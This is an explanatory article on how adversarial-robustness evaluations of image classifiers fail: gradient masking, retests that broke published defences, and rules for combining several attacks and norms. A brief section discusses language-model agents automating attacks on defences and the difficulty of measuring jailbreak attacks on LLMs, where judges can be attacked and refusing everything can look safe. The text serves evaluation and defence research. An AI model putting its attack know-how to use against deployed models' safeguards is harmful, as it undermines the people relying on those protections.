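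A randomised defence can also make an attack fail, because the gradient changes on every run. The defence might, for example, resize each image by a random amount before classifying it. Suppose one pixel's gradient entry is 3, 2, −1, −1 or −1, with equal probability. The average is 0.4, so raising the pixel value raises the expected loss, but three of the five draws point the other way. FGSM uses a single draw, while PGD uses a new draw at each step, so its steps partly cancel out. A perturbation that raises the average loss far enough will still make the model misclassify the image on most draws. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) finds such perturbations by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step.

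An attack can also fail because the loss surface is jagged. For example, the loss might change by 0.5δ − 0.01 sin(1000δ) as the attacker moves a distance δ from the image. The first term rises steadily, and the second adds ripples that are only 0.01 high but steep enough to determine the slope almost everywhere. At δ = 0 the slope is −9.5, so FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves to −0.1 and lowers the loss by 0.055. Moving to +0.1 would have raised it by the same amount. PGD does little better, because the slope has the correct sign at only about 52% of positions.

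*k*-Winners Take All, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, is designed to make the loss jump as the image changes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that the loss jumped between plateaus when they changed the image by less than 0.1%. Their attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This took two million gradients per image, a thousand times as many as 20 restarts of 100-step PGD. The attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

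The loss can also be flat around the image but steep further out. PGD's random start may then land on the slope, while FGSM, which starts at the image itself, has no useful gradient to follow. Single-step adversarial training sometimes produces a network on which FGSM fails but other attacks still succeed, a problem known as catastrophic overfitting.

### Retests of published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine proposed a way to detect adversarial examples, which its creators did not intend as a defence. Seven of the nine methods relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues attacked each one under the norm and budget its paper had used, and broke six completely and one partially, a defence for MNIST that kept 55% accuracy.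 The other two methods were forms of adversarial training, and one of them, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether evaluations had improved since then. Evaluations appeared better because more of them included adaptive attacks, which the evaluator designs for a particular defence, knowing how it works. Almost no defence papers included one in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. The team chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences to illustrate different strategies, and broke all thirteen with known techniques. In twelve cases the creators acknowledged that the attacks worked, and in the other they did not reply.

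| Defence | Why the first attacks failed | Reported accuracy | Accuracy after retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermometer encoding | Pixel values become steps | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Very long computation | 46% | 9% |
| *k*-Winners Take All | Jagged loss | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic | 57% | under 5% |
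| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |

The first three rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the rest from Tramèr and colleagues. All use a budget of about 8/255 except the last, which uses 0.01.

The defence in the last row involves no masking. It trains several networks to disagree with one another, and its creators had tested it with ten steps of BIM, PGD and a close relative. Because these three attacks are so similar, they were likely to fail together. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%. Using 50 steps lowered it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three runs per image to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image far away and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, lowered accuracy to 5%. Repeating it on the images still classified correctly lowered accuracy to 0%.

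Another of the thirteen defences blends each input with randomly chosen images. The original evaluation averaged the perturbations from several PGD runs, which left about 57% accuracy. Averaging perturbations that each fail usually produces another that fails. Tramèr and colleagues instead passed the gradient through the blending at each step, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

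Masking can undo the benefit of adversarial training, because a network trained against a weak attack learns to resist only that attack. Thermometer encoding, which turns a pixel value of 0.66 into the digits 1111110000, reportedly reached 80% accuracy when combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone.

### Warning signs

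Carlini and colleagues list results that should not occur if the attacks are working. One is a single-step attack, such as FGSM, outperforming an iterative one. An iterative attack can reach any perturbation that FGSM can, and it can also change direction between steps, so if it does worse, it is probably stuck or badly configured. Plotting the loss at each step for one image often shows which.

Accuracy should also fall as the budget grows, since a larger budget allows all the same perturbations and more. It may stay flat over a short range of budgets, but over a wide range a working attack should cause the model to misclassify many more images.

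At a large enough budget, accuracy must fall to the level of random guessing. With ε = 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square. The model gives that square a single label, so with ten equally common classes it can be right for at most 10% of the images. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.2 already makes most images unrecognisable. The paper that proposed the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5. It cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy so far above 10% at that budget was evidence of masking. Tramèr and colleagues traced the problem to a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code.

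Gradient-free attacks should not beat gradient-based ones, because an attacker with access to the gradients can use either kind. Some gradient-free attacks estimate gradients by querying the model, some use only its predicted labels, and transfer attacks reuse perturbations computed on another network. The thermometer paper's own results showed this warning sign, with 80% accuracy under its white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack. Random noise is an even simpler check, since PGD has failed if it finds no perturbation that fools the model but at least one of 100,000 random perturbations does.

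Passing these checks proves little. Carlini and colleagues say their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that current gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomised models. Transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they can rarely refute a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or less.

### A curve that stays flat

A doctoral thesis contains a clear example of a flat curve. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, tested a Random-Set Neural Network, which assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes as well as to single classes. The thesis compares its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of a standard network:

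| ε | Random-set, FGSM | Random-set, PGD | Standard, FGSM | Standard, PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.53% | 93.53% | 92.08% | 92.08% |
| 0.005 | 63.42% | 60.23% | 41.54% | 23.82% |
| 0.01 | 61.73% | 59.98% | 20.88% | 2.47% |
| 0.02 | 61.67% | 59.97% | 9.18% | 0.04% |
| 0.03 | 61.53% | 59.97% | 5.81% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 60.35% | 59.97% | 4.05% | 0% |

Raising the perturbation budget ε from 0.005 to 0.05 makes the network misclassify only 307 more of the 10,000 test images under FGSM and 26 more under PGD. Manchingal explains that many correct predictions have zero loss and zero gradient, so the attacks do not affect them. He counts this as robustness, but it also describes gradient masking by saturated outputs. If the gradient is exactly zero, FGSM returns the original image at every ε, so the test at 0.05 measures clean accuracy on those images.

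The figures show that the network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 is at most 59.97%, and that a third of the images already fail at 0.005. They do not show whether the remaining images are robust. Only one of the four warning signs is clearly present. PGD is slightly stronger than FGSM, as it should be, and the budgets stop well short of the point where accuracy must reach chance. The accuracy is also suspiciously high. The network had no adversarial training, yet at 0.03 it appears to do better than the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 45.8% accuracy at about the same budget. A gradient-free attack, or a loss computed from the scores before they saturate, would be an easy way to find out more.

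The PGD attack's limited reach is a second, smaller cause of its flat curve. Ten steps of 1/255 cover a distance of 0.039, so the attack could not make full use of a budget of 0.05. This limit cannot explain why the curve is flat between 0.01 and 0.03.

Other recent work includes checks for gradient masking from the start. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 for a network of coupled oscillators with random starting states. They use a version of AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, that averages gradients over 20 random draws. They also run PGD with 10 to 100 steps, a gradient-free attack, a transfer attack and a version of the network without randomness.

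These are the right kinds of check, but several are weak against this defence. Gradient-free attacks struggle with randomness. The transfer attack uses a conventional network, although Carlini and colleagues recommend one as similar to the target as possible. Testing the version without randomness is more informative, since an attack on it needs no averaging. An attack designed around the oscillators would be an even stronger test.

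### How a mean hides a failed attack

Most of the warning signs are disagreements between two results, and averaging the results removes the disagreement. Pintor and colleagues tested several defences with the original attack and with Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, using two different losses. They then corrected the faults they had found in the original attack. The fifth column is the mean of the first three results:

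| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Mean of the three | Corrected attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 65% | 1% |
| Detector-based defence | 77% | 3% | 68% | 49% | 1% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 16% | 0% |

A reader who saw only the means might think the first two defences were reasonably robust, although in each case a single attack had already shown that the defence was nearly worthless. The third row shows that a failed attack affects the mean less as the number of attacks grows. With nine successful attacks instead of two, the failed attack's 48% would raise the mean to only 4.8%, which could be mistaken for a slight gain in robustness.

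Accuracy under a single attack is a mean over images, so it too can hide a failed attack. Suppose PGD breaks 600 of 1,000 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 500. These totals are in the expected order, but if 80 of the 500 are images that PGD failed to break, robust accuracy is at most 32%, not 40%, and those 80 images are the ones to check for gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to compare attacks image by image.

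### Automating the search for failures

Pintor and colleagues turned the diagnosis into six automatic tests, which flag an attack if:

- the gradient is zero or its computation returns an error;
- the loss differs by an average of 10% or more at 100 random points extremely close to the image;
- the final point fails although an earlier one succeeded;
- the last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total progress;
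- the perturbation fools a simplified stand-in for the model but not the model itself;
- the attack fails even with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

The third fault was common. The PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the last point instead of the best one.

The tests raised flags in the evaluations of all seven defences the team set out to correct. Correcting the evaluations lowered the defences' accuracy from 32–95% to 0–9%. No flags appeared for the two controls, a standard network and an adversarially trained one. The team then examined six more well-regarded models, and the unlimited attack failed on two to ten of the ten images for each model. The team calls those evaluations unreliable but did not find attacks that lowered the models' accuracy, so the flags are a reason for further testing, not evidence that the models are broken.

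Detecting a fault in an attack is easier to automate than fixing it. Evaluators can increase the number of steps mechanically, but designing a new loss for an unfamiliar defence takes judgement. Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

AI systems have begun to automate attacks on defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break image defences on their own. The paper's agent, a language model set up to carry out a task in many steps, broke 75% of the defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. The model that did better on the exercises did worse on the real defences, so the exercises were a poor guide to the real task. These scores date from March 2025 and are probably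 well out of date.

Better attackers alone would not produce better defences. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attacks break them. Adversarial training has withstood these attacks, but it scales poorly with model size and does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation. Certified defences based on random noise provably resist perturbations, but usually only those too small for a person to notice.

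### Language models

All these checks depend on a precise definition of failure. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on attacks against language models no longer has one, and that its problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in image classification. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the model mislabels the image and the perturbation is within the budget. An attack on a language model may aim for "harmful" text, which has no formal definition, and researchers rarely limit the input, since a model should not produce such text for any input.

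Several of the warning signs don't work for language models. Without a budget, there is no curve to inspect. Gradients are a poor guide because text consists of discrete symbols, and Rando and colleagues, citing a 2024 comparison, report that people still find worse failures than automated methods do. A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one suggests masking in image classification, but this is normal for language models, so a failed automated attack is even weaker evidence of robustness.

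Measuring success is also harder. Evaluators often use a second language model to judge whether an output is harmful, but these judges make mistakes and can be attacked too. A defence that filters outputs with a similar model can score almost perfectly because the judge misses the same harmful outputs as the filter. A model can also appear safe by refusing every request, so evaluators have to measure its usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. Retests like those of the image defences are often impossible because companies update closed models without announcing it. A second team that gets a different result may be unable to tell whether its attack was better or the model had changed.

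## Combining several attacks and several norms

Different attacks succeed on different images, so evaluators usually run several on the same image classifier and then combine the results into one score. They can average the accuracies, report the lowest one, or count an image as robust only if every attack fails. These rules can give the same model scores more than 30 points apart. The same choice arises when the attacks use different norms to measure the size of a perturbation.

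### Three rules

Suppose an evaluator runs K attacks on N images, all within the same budget. Let r(a, i) equal 1 if the model still classifies image i correctly after attack a, and 0 otherwise. The mean over attacks is

mean = (1/K) Σₐ (1/N) Σᵢ r(a, i)

The best single attack is the one that leaves the lowest accuracy:

best single attack = minₐ (1/N) Σᵢ r(a, i)

The per-image worst case takes the minimum for each image before averaging over images:

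per-image worst case = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ r(a, i)

Take ten images, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attacks.

| Attack | Images it breaks | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2 | 80% |
| B | 3, 4 | 80% |
| C | 1, 2 | 80% |

The mean accuracy and the accuracy under the best single attack are both 80%. But the evaluator has found harmful perturbations for images 1, 2, 3 and 4, so at most six of the ten images are robust, and the per-image worst-case accuracy is 60%.

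Per-image worst-case accuracy is at most the accuracy under the strongest single attack, which is at most the mean accuracy across attacks. All three are upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the lowest is always the closest to the true value.

A results table with one accuracy per attack isn't enough to work out the per-image worst case. Three attacks that each break two of ten images might all break the same two, for a worst-case accuracy of 80%, or six different ones, for 40%. The evaluator has to record which images each attack broke.

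Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the per-image worst case and call it strictly more useful than reporting each attack separately, although they note that the best single attack often comes very close to it. Reporting the per-image worst case also avoids the common result that one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y. Such a result is of little use, especially if X is strong and Y is weak.

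### What happens when evaluators add attacks

If the evaluator adds an attack D that breaks nothing, the mean rises from 80% to 85%, although the model and its known weaknesses are the same. The other two scores don't change. If the evaluator instead drops attack B, the only one that broke images 3 and 4, the mean stays at 80%, but the per-image worst case rises from 60% to 80%. Under the per-image rule, adding attacks can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, so evaluators can't inflate it with weak attacks.

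A single faulty attack can make the per-image worst case inaccurate. If a bug lets an attack exceed the budget, every image it breaks is wrongly counted against the model. Evaluators can guard against this by measuring the size of each successful perturbation and rerunning the model on the perturbed image.

Randomised models need a different version of the rule. Suppose a model misclassifies an image on 10% of runs, whatever the attacker does. If the evaluator tries 20 perturbations and counts any error as a successful attack, the image has an 88% chance of failing. Croce and Hein avoid most of this problem by running each attack's perturbations through the model five times and choosing, for each image, the attack that does best on average. For three of the nine randomised models they tested, accuracy was more than three points lower under this method than under the best single attack.

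Many papers report accuracy under FGSM, BIM and PGD together. A mean over the three gives two thirds of its weight to BIM and PGD, which are nearly identical, and one third to FGSM, which is weaker. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with twenty steps. If accuracy under BIM were also 45.8%, the mean would be 49.2%. That is 3.4 points above the PGD figure, which is itself only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

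A mean can also hide a result that needs an explanation. In *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) tested a network that learns ten groups of CIFAR-100 classes one after another. Its accuracy, averaged over the groups, was 60.91% under AutoAttack, 59.77% under PGD and 45.37% under FGSM. The mean of the three, 55.4%, looks unremarkable. But if all three attacks had the same budget, the per-image worst-case accuracy is at most 45.37%, and FGSM, a one-step attack, lowered accuracy 15 points further than AutoAttack, which suggests that the stronger attacks failed. Krukowski and colleagues attribute the low FGSM accuracy to a mismatch between the ε of the attack and the ε used in training. If FGSM had a larger budget than the other attacks, the three figures should not be combined.

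### A ranking by averages

DEEPSEC, a 2019 software platform for comparing attacks and defences, ranked defences by their average accuracy over many attacks. On CIFAR-10 it put a defence called NAT first. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis*, points out that earlier work had already found NAT less accurate under attack in every norm than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

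Averaging was only one of the reasons DEEPSEC picked the wrong defence. DEEPSEC also computed its perturbations on an undefended network and applied them to the defended ones, so every attack was a weak transfer attack. Scoring each defence by its worst case on each image, using the same results, might well have led to the wrong choice too.

DEEPSEC's percentages also had different denominators, which makes an average of them hard to interpret. It tested each defence only on the perturbed images that had fooled the undefended network. Against one defence, a single-step attack succeeded on 39% of 134 images (about 52), and a stronger iterative version of the same attack succeeded on 16.3% of 1,000 images (163).

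### AutoAttack

AutoAttack applies the per-image worst case to a fixed set of attacks. Croce and Hein designed it to need no tuning, so that everyone who uses it runs the same test. It has four parts:

- Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss. It runs once, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the DLR loss, which is insensitive to the scale of the network's scores. It runs nine times, aiming in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
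- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a minimum-norm attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It also runs once for each of the nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients. It can query the network up to 5,000 times per image.

A targeted run counts as a success if it produces any wrong label, not just the target. The targets make the search more varied, which often helps a great deal. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD with DLR beat five untargeted ones on 35 of 36 networks. On one network they lowered accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST the untargeted version was usually stronger, but Square Attack beat both.

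The ensemble uses different attacks because each can fail badly on some models. Croce and Hein compared each model's accuracy under each attack with its accuracy under the best attack. The largest gap was 89 percentage points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for Auto-PGD with DLR.

The next table shows five of their CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255, each labelled with the names of the researchers who proposed it. Each mean is calculated from the four accuracies before it.

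| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | Mean | Per-image worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carmon and colleagues | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 62.0% | 59.53% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 46.7% | 44.04% |
| Wang and Zhang | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 48.8% | 26.93% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 43.0% | 18.50% |
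| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 31.3% | 0.00% |

Wang and Zhang's network is two points more robust than Mądry and colleagues' by the mean, but 17 points less robust by the per-image worst case. The last network has a mean of 31.3%, although two of the attacks each succeed on every image.

The result of the best single attack is a much better summary than the mean. For all 49 deterministic networks in the retest, it is within 2.2 points of the per-image worst case, which supports Carlini and colleagues' remark that the two are often close. For the network of Carmon and colleagues, the difference is one image in 10,000. However, the best attack varies by network. It is usually Auto-PGD with DLR on CIFAR-10 and Square Attack on MNIST. An evaluator has to run all four attacks to find out which is best, and those runs already provide the per-image worst case.

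Square Attack was the strongest attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST networks. This is a warning sign, because gradient-free attacks should not normally beat gradient-based ones. Square Attack lowered the accuracy of the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues to 88.56%, while both versions of Auto-PGD lowered it only to 90.57%. Either the gradients of these networks are partly masked or the gradient-based attacks could be better.

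### What the retest changed

Croce and Hein's 2020 retest changed the ranking of the defences as well as their scores. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 networks they tested at exactly 8/255, one by Zhang and Xu had the highest published accuracy, 68.7%, followed by Wang and Zhang's at 66.9%. AutoAttack lowered these accuracies to 36.45% and 26.93%, which put the networks 17th and 22nd. The older network of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points and came tenth.

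Adding a second loss function accounted for most of the drop in measured accuracy for Zhang and Xu's network. The network kept 71.40% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, more than the original paper had reported, but only 37.54% against Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. A retest using cross-entropy alone would have appeared to confirm the inflated score, despite Auto-PGD's better step-size rule.

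Only one network had a higher accuracy under AutoAttack than its published figure, by 0.03 points. Its original evaluation used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence and don't claim that it is the strongest possible one.

### RobustBench

The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank models under the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, with one fixed budget for each dataset and norm. By 2022 it listed more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). For each defence, it gives the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of robust accuracy, which may come from a stronger attack.

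As of April 2026, the leading model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a score of 73.71%. A further attack lowered another model's score from 75.28% to 73.10%, and that model ranks below the leader because the ranking uses the lower figure. The best model in the 2020 retest scored 59.53% at the same budget, so the leading score has risen by about 14 points in six years.

Scores under other norms and on other datasets are not comparable with these. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 30 robust models, using 1,000 images for each. The highest accuracies were 77.1% on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and 53.9% on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. These models may not be the current leaders.

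### The cost of running everything

AutoAttack runs its attacks one after another and skips an image once any of them has broken it. This shortcut doesn't change the per-image worst case, because a later attack can't make a broken image robust again. The shortcut can't be used when computing a mean over attacks, because that requires running every attack on every image.

The amount of computation AutoAttack needs therefore depends on how robust the model is. Scionis and colleagues measure it in queries, where one query is one forward or backward pass through the network. AutoAttack used an average of 195 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 network with no robust images, about as many as a single run of Auto-PGD. It used an average of 7,566 on a network with 77.1% robust accuracy. By these figures, an image that survives all four parts takes an average of nearly 9,800 queries.

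AutoAttack's fixed design doesn't let evaluators use less computation for a rough answer or more for a better one. Two later methods use an algorithm to choose the attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* introduced AutoAE, which distributes a limited number of steps among attacks at one fixed perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues do something similar with minimum-norm attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

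A minimum-norm attack returns the size of the smallest harmful perturbation it found for each image. To combine several such attacks, Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest size for each image. If one attack breaks an image with a perturbation of 10/255 and another breaks it with one of 6/255, the image counts as broken at every budget from 6/255 up. One set of runs therefore gives the worst case for each image at every budget.

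The pool consists of seven attack algorithms, with optional random restarts and targeted runs. A greedy algorithm starts with no attacks, then repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack offers the largest improvement per extra query, averaged over 17 models. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 queries, because further steps would rarely find anything the other attacks had missed.

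Scionis and colleagues then compared the resulting ensembles with AutoAttack on 13 models that had played no part in the selection. At AutoAttack's usual budgets and 12,000 queries, the results were:

| Norm | Models on which the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack | Average accuracy compared with AutoAttack | AutoAttack's queries per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower | 219 to 3,682 |
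| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower | 372 to 7,006 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher | 192 to 6,691 |

Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The ensembles match or beat AutoAttack in 28 of 39 cases, but use 1.7 to 62 times as many queries. Under ℓ2, extra computation explains little of the advantage, since the 4,000-query ensemble also matches or beats AutoAttack on all 13 models. On one CIFAR-10 network it lowered accuracy to 70.2%, while AutoAttack used 6,983 queries and reached 70.9%. The biggest difference was on an ImageNet model, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the 12,000-query ensemble.

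Under ℓ∞, the norm that most evaluations use, AutoAttack is still slightly stronger and needs less compute. The gap averages 0.2 points, or only two images in 1,000. The comparison also favours AutoAttack somewhat, because the greedy algorithm chose its attacks for their performance over a range of budgets, not just the one in the table.

Under the per-image rule, evaluators can pool the results of AutoAttack and an ensemble, and the combined score will be at least as low as either one alone. Pooling would also help because the ensembles contain only gradient-based attacks, while AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences that mask their gradients.

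### The lower envelope of many attacks

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) plotted accuracy against budget for 576 attacks and traced the lowest accuracy at each budget. They split eight known attacks into components, such as the loss function, the random start and the rule for updating the image, and recombined them in every possible way, which produced 568 new attacks. No single attack gave the lowest accuracy at every budget, so they defined a theoretical "Pareto Ensemble Attack" that uses the best one at each budget.

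The lower envelope uses only the strongest single attack at each budget, so it can still overstate robustness. In the ten-image example, three attacks each leave 80% accuracy, so the envelope at that budget is 80%, but the per-image worst case is 60%. An attacker who can try several attacks on each image can therefore do better than the envelope suggests.

The term "lower envelope" can also refer to a stricter calculation. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, describes AttackBench, a benchmark of 102 attack implementations. Its envelope uses the smallest distance that any attack found for each image, as the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues do. Two curves with the same name can differ by many points, so readers need to check whether the minimum was taken over whole attacks or separately for each image.

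An attack can also rank poorly by itself and still be valuable in a combination. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues ranked 192 attacks for each norm by the budget they needed to push accuracy below 1%. Under ℓ2, FAB and a similar attack, DeepFool, ranked 137th and 136th because they failed on a few images, which kept accuracy from falling below 1%. Yet both broke most images with very small perturbations, and their accuracy curves fell almost vertically. In an ensemble, another attack could break the remaining images, while FAB would still contribute its small perturbations on the others.

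AttackBench also shows how much an attack's performance depends on its software implementation. Cinà and colleagues score each attack by how close it comes to the combined result of all the attacks, with 100% for a perfect match. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. The weaker implementation would make every model look more robust in a mean over attacks, but it would not change the per-image worst case, provided that some other attack broke the same images.

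### Several norms

So far, all the attacks in a combination have had the same norm and budget. A model can do well in one norm and badly in another, and averaging over norms hides this, much as averaging over attacks hides differences between attacks. Scionis and colleagues measured each of their models under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with budgets of 12, 0.5 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table shows four of these models under the 12,000-query ensembles. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

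| Model | Norms used in adversarial training | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Mean | Worst norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 7.8% | 62.7% | 66.7% | 45.7% | 7.8% |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% | 45.1% | 36.0% |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% | 49.9% | 35.7% |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% | 54.9% | 43.6% |

C6 and C9 have almost the same mean because C6's 30.7-point lead under ℓ∞ nearly cancels its 32.5-point deficit under ℓ1. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 12 can make C6 misclassify more than nine images in ten. RobustBench has no ℓ1 ranking, so this weakness would not show up there.

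Worst-norm scores distinguish C6 from C9, but they don't show that training on all three norms is the best way to get broad robustness. C11, trained only against ℓ2 attacks, beats C9 in every column. Because the models differ in more than the norm used in training, the table doesn't show which choice of norm is best. It does show that the norms used to train a model poorly predict the norms in which it is robust.

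Even the worst norm can overstate robustness, for the same reason as the best single attack. The strictest score counts an image as robust only if it survives every attack in every norm:

union accuracy = (1/N) Σᵢ minₚ minₐ r(p, a, i)

Here p runs over the norms and a over the attacks in each norm. "Union" refers to the set of allowed perturbations, which contains every perturbation that fits at least one of the budgets. For C9, 403 of the 1,000 images survive under ℓ1 and 360 under ℓ∞. The union accuracy could be close to 36% if these are largely the same images, but it would be zero if no image survives under both norms. Determining which case is closer to the truth requires results for individual images.

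### The case for the union

The main argument for the union is that an attacker who wants a model to misread an image can try a faint change to every pixel, then a strong change to a few, and use whichever works. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh argued for this standard in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), noting that a defence designed for one type of perturbation offers no guarantee against others and sometimes makes the model more vulnerable to them.

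A mean over norms measures robustness against an attacker who picks a norm at random. Carlini points out that nobody would attack a system this way, and worked out what a score of 60% meant in DEEPSEC. An attacker who picks ℓ∞ with a probability of 50%, ℓ2 with 45% and ℓ0 with 5%, and then picks a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time. The probabilities come from the mix of attacks that DEEPSEC averaged.

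Robustness to the union of several perturbation types is hard to achieve. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one type of perturbation must reduce robustness to another. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, no model trained against several types matched the models trained against each type separately. A union score will therefore usually be lower than a score for a single norm, and the two don't belong in the same ranking.

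It can also penalise a model for lacking robustness that its creators never claimed. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack in another norm does not break a defence claimed to be robust to ℓ2 perturbations, although it may show that the defence is of limited use. By that standard, the 7.8% for C6 doesn't refute any claim about ℓ∞ robustness, but it matters to someone deciding whether to use C6 where attackers can make other kinds of changes.

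The result also depends on the budgets. If one norm has a more generous budget than the others, accuracy under that norm alone can determine the score. If the ℓ1 budget were much smaller than 12, C6 would be more accurate under ℓ1 attacks and its union accuracy could rise.

The union does not cover every attacker either. Tramèr and Boneh also tested attacks that mix two types of perturbation, and these lowered accuracy further. For example, an attacker could add half of a perturbation that changes twelve values by the full range to half of one that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255. The sum can exceed both the ℓ1 budget of 12 and the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so it lies outside the union, even though each original perturbation was within one of the budgets.

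### When a mean makes sense

A mean is appropriate when nobody is choosing the worst case, as with camera noise or bad weather. The average accuracy over many random disturbances is then a fair estimate of how often the model will be right. Carlini and colleagues note that this is easy to measure by sampling a few hundred or thousand cases. The mean of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ accuracies is a different quantity, because each of those accuracies is measured against an attacker who has already searched for the worst perturbation in that norm.

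Such a mean could describe a population of attackers who can each make only one kind of change. For example, one attacker might only be able to put a sticker on a road sign, which alters a few pixels strongly, while another can edit the digital image and may prefer to alter all the pixels slightly. If neither can do what the other does, the expected accuracy over all attacks is the mean of the accuracies against each kind, weighted by that kind's share of attacks.

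Limited computing power can also restrict attackers. Sheatsley and colleagues argue that an attack that takes days is of little use against a system that works in real time. They therefore add computing time to the size of the perturbation, with a weight the evaluator chooses. If all attackers have time for only one gradient step, the relevant figure is the accuracy under FGSM, not a mean over FGSM, BIM and PGD. A mean over those attacks would be right only if the weights matched how often real attackers use each one.

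Carlini and colleagues make the related point that if attacks are unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, robustness may not be worth any loss of accuracy on unaltered images. This reasoning also amounts to a weighted mean, with most of the weight on clean accuracy.

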